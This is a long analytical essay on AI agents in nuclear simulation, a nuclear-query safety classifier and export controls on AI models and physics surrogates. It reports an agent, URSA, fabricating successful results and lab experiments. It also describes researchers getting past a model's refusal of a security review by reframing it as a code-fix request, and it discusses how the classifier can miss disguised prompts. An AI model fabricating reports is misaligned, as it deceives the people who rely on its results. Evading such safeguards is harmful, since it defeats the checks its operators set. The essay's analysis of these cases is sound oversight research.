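Grosskopf and colleagues connected their agent system, URSA, to Helios, a one-dimensional code for laser-fusion targets. They asked URSA to find a target with a high neutron yield. One part of the system proposed a starting design, and another ran Helios and used each result to choose the next design. URSA found a near-optimal target in fewer than ten runs. Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, needed 47 runs in its best trial and more than 60 in another.

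The two methods started with different information. URSA's instructions included a published paper on a closely related type of target, and its language models had presumably learned some fusion physics in training. Bayesian optimisation had only the results of its own runs. The experiment therefore shows how much published knowledge can help an agent, but not that the agent searches better than an optimiser with the same knowledge.

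URSA also invented results. During development, a fault in the connecting software prevented it from using Helios. The agent noted the problem, then reported a successful search, with a convincing graph and a best design. In another project, it claimed to have made and tested metal alloys, although it had no laboratory. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend logging an agent's actions independently of the language model, because a reader who sees only the final report can easily miss a fabrication.

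Livermore's system is called MADA, for Multi-Agent Design Assistant. Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, describe how it works on fusion capsules:

1. A scientist states a goal in English, and a planning agent divides the work.
2. One agent edits the input file for MARBL, a Livermore code that calculates several kinds of physics together.
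3. Another submits the runs to a supercomputer, watches them and restarts any that fail.
4. A design agent examines the results and can train a surrogate on them. A typical surrogate needs about 3,000 simulations and an hour of training.
5. The design agent tries new capsules on the surrogate, looks at the resulting graphs and decides what to change.

In one demonstration, the agent went through nine rounds of 20 designs, and the surrogate predicted that all 20 in the ninth round would exceed the ignition threshold. The surrogate may have overrated some of them. Shachar and colleagues say that using such designs in real experiments would require calibration against measurements and further validation. They also acknowledge that an ordinary optimiser would have succeeded at the task. The agent was more convenient because the scientist could state the goal loosely and change it in conversation.

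In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) applied a later version of MADA to larger jobs, studying instabilities that can spoil a fusion implosion. In one study it ran 40 simulations in about 40 minutes and improved the design score by 10 per cent. The team estimates that this work would normally take a person days, mostly spent preparing files and processing output. In another study MADA managed about 1,800 MARBL runs with ten adjustable inputs, and people approved each new batch before it started.

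Menon and colleagues gave MADA's agents a surrogate model and asked them to suppress an instability. The agents found the best known solution in all five attempts. When asked to amplify the instability instead, they found a good solution each time but missed the best one.

The same users can therefore work with both surrogates and general-purpose models. A laboratory with an agent, a simulation code and enough computing power can have the agent build a surrogate for each new problem. Scientists from all three American weapons laboratories worked on MADA, with some funding from the weapons simulation programme, although the published studies concern fusion energy and basic fluid physics.

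### Programs written by agents

An agent can also write simulation code. *spectroxide* (2026) is a program that calculates small distortions in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Its developers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a general instruction and some key papers. The agent produced a working first version in about 21 hours of activity over two days. That version contained errors in the physics, and people spent about three more weeks developing the program with the agent.

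Other researchers supervised the AI more closely. In *Physics Is All You Need*, Nguyen supervised Claude Code for 12 working days while it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines for predicting how galaxies cluster. The program's results agree with those of an established code to within about 1 per cent. Nguyen recorded 15 problems that called for supervision, and the agent resolved ten of them by itself.

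Two newer programs are closer to nuclear engineering. *KINTORA* (2026), which Claude wrote under a scientist's direction, calculates the behaviour of plasma in a tokamak. Every change to the program had to pass fixed acceptance tests before it could be saved. According to the paper, these tests, rather than trust in the assistant, made it safe to delegate the work. They can catch only the kinds of error they cover. *Slipstream* (2026) models particle beams. AI agents wrote most of it over about 12 weeks, in 100 to 150 hours of working sessions, and the work would have cost about $400 at Anthropic's list prices. Its developers checked it against established codes and exact formulas, because an agent's code can pass the agent's own tests and still get the physics wrong.

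None of these programs calculates neutron transport, but the mathematics is of similar difficulty, and the basic Monte Carlo loop is in every textbook on the subject. An agent of late 2026 could very probably write a simple neutron code, but a mature one would take much more work. According to OpenMC's *Agentic Development Tools*, OpenMC has roughly two million tokens of source code (a token is a short piece of text). In early 2026 Claude Code could normally process about a tenth of that at once, so it could overlook related parts of the program that used different names. OpenMC's developers now document tools to help agents find these related parts.

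### Whether controlling source code still matters

OpenMC had already weakened the control on access to ordinary neutron codes, and agents weaken it further. The researcher behind AutoFLUKA, an early agent for radiation simulations, did not have access to MCNP, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Using text generating AI to power nuclear research* (2025). The restriction led him to build the agent around a similar code, FLUKA, and the university says others could easily adapt the method to MCNP.

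A program an agent has just written also lacks MCNP's validation record. Its owner could check it on civil problems against OpenMC and published benchmark experiments, much as *Slipstream* did with its own code, but a newcomer to weapons design would have no comparable codes or experiments to check it against.

Agents could also make source code more useful to someone who obtains it. In the Wen Ho Lee case, the defence argued that weapons codes would be of little use to people who lacked the experience to run them. An agent could supply some of that experience by reading the program, explaining its approximations and showing how to prepare input files. Ji and Boriskina's catalogue is a civil example, in which a language model turned source code into instructions that made the program easier to use.

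The case for controlling general transport codes is therefore getting weaker, but the case for protecting classified codes is at least as strong as before. Protecting material data, test results and input files is even more important, because an AI agent can write a program from textbooks but cannot measure how a material behaves in a nuclear explosion.

### OpenAI models on Venado

An agent inside a weapons laboratory can have access to all of these. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the company's agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos said at the time that the machine would move to a classified network.

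In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado computer was running OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called it the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind. The laboratory lists the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats among the subjects of study. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said the agency was using its computers to support AI work on diagnostic data, experimental designs and the running of its facilities.

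The announcement does not mention weapon design, although the "other pressing national security research areas" it lists could include it. It also reports no results from the classified work. The announcement matters because a commercial model that millions of people had used was now available to scientists who hold secret codes and data. The model can help them work with those materials without having been trained on any secrets, because they can supply what it needs for each task.

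### Teaching reactor physics and withholding weapons physics

A company that offers a model to the public wants it to help nuclear engineering students and refuse people who are designing weapons, but both groups need the transport equation. Refusing to explain the equation would hamper the students without keeping it from weapon designers, since it is in textbooks.

A model can still refuse requests based on their subject. It can explain why a reactor is stable, work through the four-factor formula and write an OpenMC file for a fuel rod, while declining to discuss the design of a nuclear explosive. This works when the purpose of a question is clear. General skills are harder to withhold, because a request to fix an error in a hydrodynamics program may look the same whether the user studies car crashes or weapons. Inspectors enforcing the ban on weapons modelling in Iran would have had the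 same difficulty.

The company also has to know how much its model can do, and it may not be able to find out alone. When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI found that the released version did 20 per cent better than its older GPT-4o on 222 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as reactor physics, enrichment and the theft of nuclear material. It also tested o1 on 87 questions that required expert and tacit knowledge. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but said it could not properly assess some steps of the process because it had used no classified information.

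System cards can be more specific about other dangers than about nuclear weapons. An outside summary, *Section 2*, describes detailed results in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) on chemical and biological weapons and on the model's ability to act autonomously. Tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are harder to publish in such detail, because the people best qualified to grade the answers often cannot say publicly which ones are right.

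### The NNSA classifier

Anthropic had specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration test its Claude models in a top secret setting from April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

The partners then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, August 2025). NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing classified information, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. To test it, Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the intended labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process. Because the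 prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show NNSA its customers' conversations.

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall it labelled 96.2 per cent correctly. These figures imply the make-up of the test. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were concerning, all the errors came from the 5.2 per cent of them that the classifier missed, so

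$$0.052\,h = 1-0.962 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h\approx 0.73$$

Roughly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore concerning. Such conversations are rare in real use, so the result on benign prompts matters more than their share of the test suggests. That result is also uncertain, because the benign sample was small. If the test had 300 prompts, about 80 were benign, and finding no false alarms among 80 is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to nearly 4 per cent.

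Even a low false alarm rate matters when almost all conversations are benign. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects are concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also flag about 10,000 benign conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be concerning.

The classifier raised some false alarms after Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the original test because nobody had written those questions with the classifier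 in mind.

The classifier's detection rate in real use is uncertain. Anthropic says its artificial prompts were clear examples, but a person with something to hide would try to be less clear. The company can examine the conversations the classifier flags, but nobody knows how many concerning ones it misses. The test measures whether the classifier recognises a dangerous question, not whether Claude could have given a correct and useful answer.

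### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier had much to protect. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports her criticism (Gault, 2025). According to the institute's summary, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect and Anthropic's promise is security theatre.

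The usual reply is the combination argument from the *Progressive* case, that a model trained only on public facts might assemble them into something no public source contains. Language models do combine information from different texts. For example, the agent that wrote the first version of *spectroxide* worked from published papers and produced a program that had not existed before. A company also cannot be sure that its training data contain no secrets, because leaked material circulates on the web and the government will not confirm which of it is accurate.

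The combination argument shows that a model could reveal something sensitive, but not that any model has. The model also has to pick the right facts. If it picks the wrong ones, its account will be just as fluent, and a user without test data could hardly tell the difference.

Khlaaf's objection is convincing for measurements. If a material property can come only from a nuclear test and nobody has published it, a model cannot work it out from public text. The objection is much less convincing for concepts and methods, which a capable person, and perhaps a capable model, can derive from open physics. A classifier for public models is a reasonable precaution against a model doing this, as long as nobody treats the classifier's score as a measure of how dangerous the model is.

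### The Law Reform Institute's test

The best public evidence that models can produce restricted military information comes from tests that covered undisclosed military topics and were not specifically about nuclear technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of the US Munitions List. The institute worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under its export rules. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data.

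The testers asked plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined user would probably have obtained more. However, nobody built anything from the answers, so their accuracy is unknown. The institute calls the work a proof of concept and has not published how often the models produced such information. It also keeps the categories secret to avoid guiding misuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included nuclear weapons effects (Category XVI).

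The finding also depends on one expert's view of what the rules cover. Information in the public domain is exempt, but Just Security argues that a model's answer can fall outside the exemption when it combines scattered facts into something new. Whether such an answer is legally an export is a separate question. Information can also match the wording of a control list and still add little to what its reader could find elsewhere. The test therefore supports the claim that public models can produce controlled information in response to ordinary questions, but it does not show that they can help design a nuclear weapon.

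## Whether a trained model is itself a controlled item

A model's answer can match the wording of a control list even though the model itself is on no list. Part 810 and the Commerce Control List cover nuclear codes but have no entry for networks trained on the codes' output, so officials have to determine the status of a model's weights from definitions written for other things. They can start from where the model came from or what its holder can do with it, and these often lead to different conclusions.

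### The inheritance argument

The argument from a model's origin has three premises:

- The government controls the code or data behind the model.
- The model preserves whatever made that code or data worth controlling.
- An item's legal status depends on its content and function, whatever its form.

If all of these hold, existing rules already control the model. Classification works in much the same way, since classified information stays classified when someone paraphrases it or turns it into a graph. Without a principle like this, people could escape controls on a program by converting it into weights.

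The government controls MCNP, but its results can have a different status from the program itself, and a surrogate is trained only on the results. Researchers routinely publish results calculated with MCNP, and Part 810 does not apply to published information. If 500 such results could lawfully appear in a journal, it is hard to see why a network fitted to them should need authorization. The Department of Energy made the same distinction when it declassified Lasnex results for unclassified fusion targets, while the source code stayed under export control.

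Whether a surrogate model retains the controlled aspect of a code depends on why the government controls that code. MCNP comes under Part 810 because it can model a reactor core. A surrogate that handles only storage casks lacks that capability, while one trained on core simulations retains some of it. A surrogate of a weapons code would reproduce the effects of the code's secret approximations without listing them.

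Whether information is controlled depends on its content and sometimes on its form. Just Security points out that the legal definitions of technical data and technology depend on what the information is needed for, and apply equally to a blueprint, a photocopy and text from an AI model. But the Commerce rule on deemed exports covers source code and not the compiled program, although both do the same calculation. Publication also matters, because information that would otherwise need a licence no longer needs one once it has been lawfully published.

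When American officials have wanted control to pass from one AI model to another, they have written a rule for it. The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered the weights of some advanced models. A note extended the rule's reach abroad to models that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) or quantized (stored with fewer digits per weight). Both processes start from the controlled weights, whereas a surrogate starts from random weights and is trained on a simulation code's outputs. That is closer to distillation, which the note does not mention. The note suggests that the bureau did not want to rely on a general principle that control is inherited, but it does not prove that control never passes without a rule, because a note can simply spell out what was already true.

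### Whether a surrogate is a "variant" of MCNP

A licence can restrict a surrogate even where export law does not. RSICC's single-user licence forbids passing on MCNP or any variant of it, and RSICC's 2016 export agreement also covers programs derived from MCNP.

In ordinary usage, a variant of a program is a modified version, such as a copy of MCNP to which a user has added a new kind of tally. A surrogate contains no MCNP source code and can do only a small part of MCNP's work, so "variant" describes it poorly. "Derived from MCNP" fits better, since the surrogate could not exist without MCNP runs. But the same is true of every graph and safety report based on the program, and RSICC plainly does not expect engineers to treat those as copies of MCNP.

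The user's declared purpose may be a bigger obstacle. An engineer who obtained MCNP to check one storage cask, then used it to train a network for public release, has probably gone beyond that purpose. This would breach the licence whether or not the network is a variant. The licence binds only the people who signed it, so the government would need export law to restrict what a stranger does with the downloaded weights. RSICC could remove much of the doubt for future users by stating in its licence whether they may train models on the program's output and share them.

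### The "required" and "specially designed" tests

Whether software or information is controlled often depends on two phrases in international control lists. In a 2026 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann explains how they might apply to AI. Software that a list does not describe directly may still be controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology is controlled when it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or function that put the item on the list.

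Under SIPRI's approach, exporters look for signs of a model's intended purpose at each stage of building it. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely be "required" for any particular one. Training data reveal more about the purpose as people select, label and structure them for a task, and the trained model usually reveals the most.

The two tests give sensible results for a reactor surrogate. The Fourier neural operator is a general design for predicting fields, so publishing its architecture would not meet either test. A collection of 5,000 simulations of one company's reactor core has a much narrower purpose, as does a network trained on them.

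The "specially designed" test can also reverse the inheritance argument. A general neutron transport code is unlikely to count as specially designed for reactors under European law, because hospitals and oil companies also use such codes. A surrogate trained only to predict power in a reactor core does not have these other uses. A European exporter might therefore need a licence for the surrogate but not for the code that produced its training data.

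The "required" test is harder to apply. A surrogate that only speeds up a calculation is not strictly required, since an engineer could reach the same design with the slower code. But if the existence of any alternative meant that an item was not required, few blueprints would meet the test either. Brockmann writes that some governments already interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others, and calls on governments to publish guidance on both tests.

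American law may also cover a trained model simply because of what it is for. ECCN 0D999 covers software for neutronic calculations, and a network that returns k for a fuel assembly performs such a calculation, so neither test is needed. The practical effect would be small, because 0D999 restricts exports so lightly.

It is also unclear whether weights count as software. The Commerce rules define software as programs, while weights are numbers that a program uses. Sharing controlled weights with a foreign colleague in the United States would be a deemed export if the weights are technology, but not if they are part of a compiled program. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the Commerce definition of technology includes the word "models". But the word has been there since at least 1996, in a list of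 things such as blueprints and diagrams, so it is weak evidence that the definition covers neural networks.

### The capability argument

The rival argument is that governments control a code because of what people can do with it, so they should control any model that lets people do the same thing, whatever the model's origin. On this view, a surrogate of weapons conditions could need control even if its makers used only OpenMC and public data, while a surrogate of storage casks would not need it even if its makers used MCNP.

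The capability argument fits the counterfactual test for a weapons-design asset, which also depends on what a holder gains. It is also harder to evade, because changing the source of the training data would not change whether a model is controlled. Under the inheritance argument, a company could escape the control by training a network on OpenMC runs instead of MCNP runs, even though the network would give nearly the same answers.

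The weakness of a control based on advantage is that someone has to measure the model's capability. A laboratory's records can show which code it used, but finding out what a network does requires tests, which cover only the inputs the testers choose. For weapons questions, the testers would also need classified answers to check the model against. A surrogate that gives its holder an advantage today may give none once a better public code appears, so the control would also need regular review.

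Controlling every model with a certain ability would also raise a legal difficulty. Present law exempts published information from control however useful it is, except under the special rules for nuclear secrets, so a government would have to decide whether publishing a model's weights still ends the control. If it does, releasing the file to everyone, the most dangerous act, would also remove it from control. Otherwise, officials would be restricting a public file while textbooks and open-source codes with the same content remained free.

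### ECCN 4E091

The United States has listed AI model weights as a controlled item once, using computing power as a proxy for capability. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091, which, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The E in the number means that weights were classified as technology rather than software.

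The threshold could rise. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a company released a more advanced open-weight model, closed models trained with fewer operations than it would also be excluded. The rule also exempted intentional publication, and its conditions for foreign data centres did not prohibit access to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send questions to a hosted model.

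No ordinary physics surrogate would have come near the threshold. The Lattice surrogate, which imitates a toy reactor assembly, took about 5,650 seconds to train on eight graphics processors. Even if each performed a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the peak for a powerful chip, the total would be

$$8\times 5650\times 10^{15}\approx 4.5\times 10^{19}$$

This is about one two-millionth of 10²⁶. Training computation is a poor guide to how sensitive a surrogate is, although it may be a reasonable rough measure of a general-purpose model's ability. A small network trained on classified simulations could be far more sensitive than a large one trained on public text.

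Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. These reports contradict *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), in which the law professor Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

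The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that the government never enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removes ECCN 4E091. The entry was therefore still formally in force, though unenforced, when Commerce restricted two AI models by another route that June.

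### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or giving any foreign national access to them. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

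The government was concerned about cybersecurity, not nuclear technology. A company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws and write attack code. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

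Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy institute, describes the research behind the dispute. Researchers gave the models open-source programs with known and planted flaws and asked for a security review. After Fable 5 refused, they asked for the code to be fixed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the paper, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity because defenders need this kind of help. The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass enabled, and the public evidence is not enough to settle the question.

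Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. It cited two legal grounds:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
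- A regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown notes that the letter also did not identify any controlled item for which the models were required technology.

Legion LegalTech, a California company whose software relied on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech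 sues US* (2026).

The government withdrew the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The end of the controls gave Legion the access it wanted but did not establish whether the order had been lawful.

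The episode shows what Commerce is willing to do, but not whether a court would allow it. It also suggests how officials might treat a physics model. Just Security notes that Commerce can send the same kind of letter about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. A letter to a company offering a weapons-related surrogate could cite a nuclear end use, a more natural basis than the one Commerce used against Anthropic. Commerce would still have to show that the company was exporting something.

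### Control of the weights

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, access to the running model, and its outputs. He thinks export law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself. Someone who has them can run the model without its maker's permission.

A control on weights restricts few people when the model is a hosted chatbot, because the weights stay on the company's servers and ordinary users never receive them. The control would mainly affect foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's safety problems.

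An engineer who wants a surrogate for a reactor study normally downloads a file small enough to email. A control on weights would therefore apply to most transfers. If the weights are controlled technology, emailing them to another country is clearly an export, but it is uncertain whether a particular surrogate meets the definition of controlled technology.

### Whether access is a release

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model does not export it. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Commerce explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, not just give someone a chance to see it. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code.

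Commerce might reply that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy the model through distillation. The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can, with much work, partly reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed export rule covers only source code. The essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as release just because distillation is possible.

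This is persuasive for Fable, because its imitators need millions of exchanges and still get an imperfect copy. It is weaker for a surrogate, which someone could probably copy from a few hundred answers. Access to such a model can be almost as good as possession, so there is little practical reason to treat the two differently. The wording of the rule still supports the essay, because the user receives answers and trains a new set of weights.

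Past practice also supports the essay. Commerce told companies in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on an American server was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says this applies only if users cannot download the program or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that members did not think it already had that power.

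The November 2026 rule partly restricts this freedom. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. The control applies to the chips and depends on the amount of computing, so a small surrogate that produces a result in a fraction of a second would fall far below the limit.

Part 810 is stricter than the Commerce rules described above. Some foreign users need the Energy Department's approval even to run MCNP on RSICC's cloud server. An American company that let engineers in India use a reactor-core surrogate online could therefore need authorization under Part 810, even if Commerce would not consider the service an export.

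### Whether outputs are exports

Just Security argues for paying more attention to a model's outputs because an answer can be an export even if access to the model is not. If a user in another country asks for controlled technical information and receives it, the information has crossed the border, regardless of whether a model composed it.

The article also considers who the exporter is. The user cannot be the exporter, because the user receives the information. The article concludes that the company running a closed model is the most defensible choice, because it decides who has access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties for export violations do not require intent, so a company might be liable even when a user tricked its model.

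A model's answer to one person is not a publication, since nobody else receives it, even if the company argues that the model itself is public. The exemption for public information is also narrower in the State Department's rules than in the Commerce Department's, so the same answer might be exempt under one and controlled under the other.

Rozenshtein finds a similar theory arguable for cyberattack code, but the Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether it could have justified the June order. Commerce restricted the models as a whole without naming any controlled outputs. Most of Fable's answers did not involve anything on a control list, and an answer that a model might give in the future has not been released to anyone.

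The output theory therefore works best for specific answers. A number such as k for a storage cask is unlikely to be controlled technology, but a series of answers that guides the design of a reactor core for a client in an unlisted country looks much more like the technical assistance that Part 810 regulates. This would be true whether the answers came from MCNP, a surrogate or a chatbot, because the amount and purpose of the help matter more than the kind of program.

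### Whether weights can be "born secret"

Nuclear weapons information comes under a stricter law, under which the status of the weights matters even if nobody exports them. Zhang and Henderson argue that an open-weight model could be "born secret" if its weights contain restricted nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The model, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information, would be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded it. They suggest that only the outputs might be secret if a model is closed and has effective filters. They add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model.

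The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data is broad enough to support the argument that a trained model is itself a controlled item. The argument is strongest when the model has memorized a secret document, because its weights then store the document much as a disk would. It would be strange if converting the document into weights removed the controls on it.

It is weaker when a model trained on public text could work something out if asked. A physicist may know enough to derive a secret, but the law does not treat the physicist's brain as Restricted Data before the derivation exists. A model that needs a series of questions, a simulation code and several corrections to reach a result may be closer to the physicist than to the disk. The Act does not define where ability ends and information begins. It would also be difficult to isolate "those weights" responsible for a fact, because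 a network usually spreads what it has learned over many weights that also serve other purposes.

Whether a model is open or closed matters more to whether information has been disclosed than to whether it is classified. If a model's weights contain Restricted Data, they do so even when the model is closed, and the company would be storing that data on ordinary servers. Filters only reduce the chance that the data gets out. The argument therefore has broader consequences than Zhang and Henderson suggest, and courts might hesitate to accept it for that reason.

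They also argue that developers who warn publicly about nuclear risks give prosecutors evidence that they had reason to believe their models could do harm. That is possible, but general warnings about future models are weak evidence of what a company knew about a particular answer. Punishing companies for discussing risks openly would also be a poor result. Developers have some protection because the Energy Department must make a written decision before it classifies private work.

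### Five cases

| Model | By origin | By capability | American law in December 2026 | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on OpenMC runs of a civil reactor | Not controlled, unless the input files were | Not controlled if it adds little to OpenMC | Free if lawfully published; Part 810 may apply if private | Mostly |
| Surrogate trained on MCNP runs of the same reactor | Controlled, if results inherit the program's status | Same as the OpenMC surrogate | Part 810 may apply if private; MCNP licence may restrict sharing | No |
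| Surrogate trained on classified weapons runs | Controlled | Controlled if it answers weapons questions | Needs classification review before release | Need for review, yes; how to judge the weights, no |
| Remote access to a controlled surrogate | Depends on whether access transfers the model | Controlled if answers give the same help | Usually no export under past Commerce practice; Part 810 may apply | No |
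| General-purpose model trained on public text | Not controlled | Depends on what it can do | No list entry for weights; Commerce can send a letter; some outputs may be controlled | No |

The entry for the OpenMC surrogate depends on the input files. If a university invents a reactor for a paper and publishes the network trained on it, Part 810 does not apply. If a company trains the network on its own unpublished core design, the weights may convey technical data about that core.

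The MCNP surrogate of the same reactor could reveal just as much about the core and should have the same export status. Its makers also have a problem with RSICC over the promise they made, but that does not affect what the file can do. The Department of Energy might still treat a network trained on a controlled code as controlled, so an exporter who wanted certainty would have to ask before sending it abroad.

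The laboratory has to treat the surrogate trained on classified runs as secret until a reviewer releases it, even if nobody has tested its capability yet, because its weights may reveal secret results from runs the laboratory already has a duty to protect. A reviewer might eventually release such a surrogate if it covered only harmless conditions.

Officials could settle several of these cases without waiting for Congress. The Energy Department could state in its Part 810 guidance when a trained network counts as technical data. Commerce could temporarily list a type of model under its reserve category, which includes ECCN 0D521 for software. Mayer Brown suggests this for advanced AI models, once officials can describe the technical features that concern them. For a physics surrogate, the description could name the materials and conditions the model covers. Those would be a better guide to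 the model's sensitivity than its size or the program that produced its training data.

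## Whether controls on such models can be enforced

A government may have legal authority to control a model without being able to enforce the control. Lawyers dispute the legality of Commerce's June 2026 order, but it took effect within hours because one company ran both models on its own servers and chose to obey. The law may be much clearer if someone posts a controlled reactor surrogate online without authorization, but officials cannot get the copies back.

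A government could step in at six points between the first simulation run and the user's screen.

| Point of control | What it could stop | Cost to civil nuclear work | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Surrogates of conditions that only secret runs cover | Low for classified runs, high for ordinary reactor results | Anyone who can produce similar runs |
| Simulation codes | Some newcomers | Engineers from unlisted countries wait or go without | Users of open-source or foreign codes |
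| Computing power | Very large sets of training runs | Slower or dearer computing abroad | Patient users, and anyone who receives finished weights |
| Weights | Transfers by institutions that obey the law | Less sharing and checking of research | Anyone willing to copy a file |
| Remote access | Use by people the operator can identify | Registration and nationality checks | Users with false identities |
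| Answers | Plain requests for dangerous help | Refusals of some harmless questions | People who hide their purpose or run their own copy |

### Training data and codes

Control works best on training data for weapons conditions. The simulation runs that produce this data are held in a few guarded laboratories, civil engineers have no use for them, and an outsider without test results cannot produce runs that are as trustworthy. The main risk comes from insiders. Wen Ho Lee needed nearly 40 hours to move his files, but an employee could copy a small surrogate model trained on weapons runs in seconds.

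Extending the control to civil results would be far more disruptive. Reactor engineers publish calculations so that others can find the mistakes, and a few hundred results can be enough to train a simple surrogate. Officials would have to restrict ordinary journal articles to keep that material from a determined reader.

Controls on codes already hinder some students. Sara Pozzi, who taught a class on radiation shielding at the University of Michigan, said in FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals* that some foreign students had trouble getting MCNP. Some instead used Geant4, an open-source toolkit, which often gave similar results but took much longer to run.

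### Foreign availability

Export officials call this kind of substitution foreign availability. Under a 1979 American law, summarised in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a product has foreign availability if controlled countries can get it from non-American sources without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the control is ineffective.

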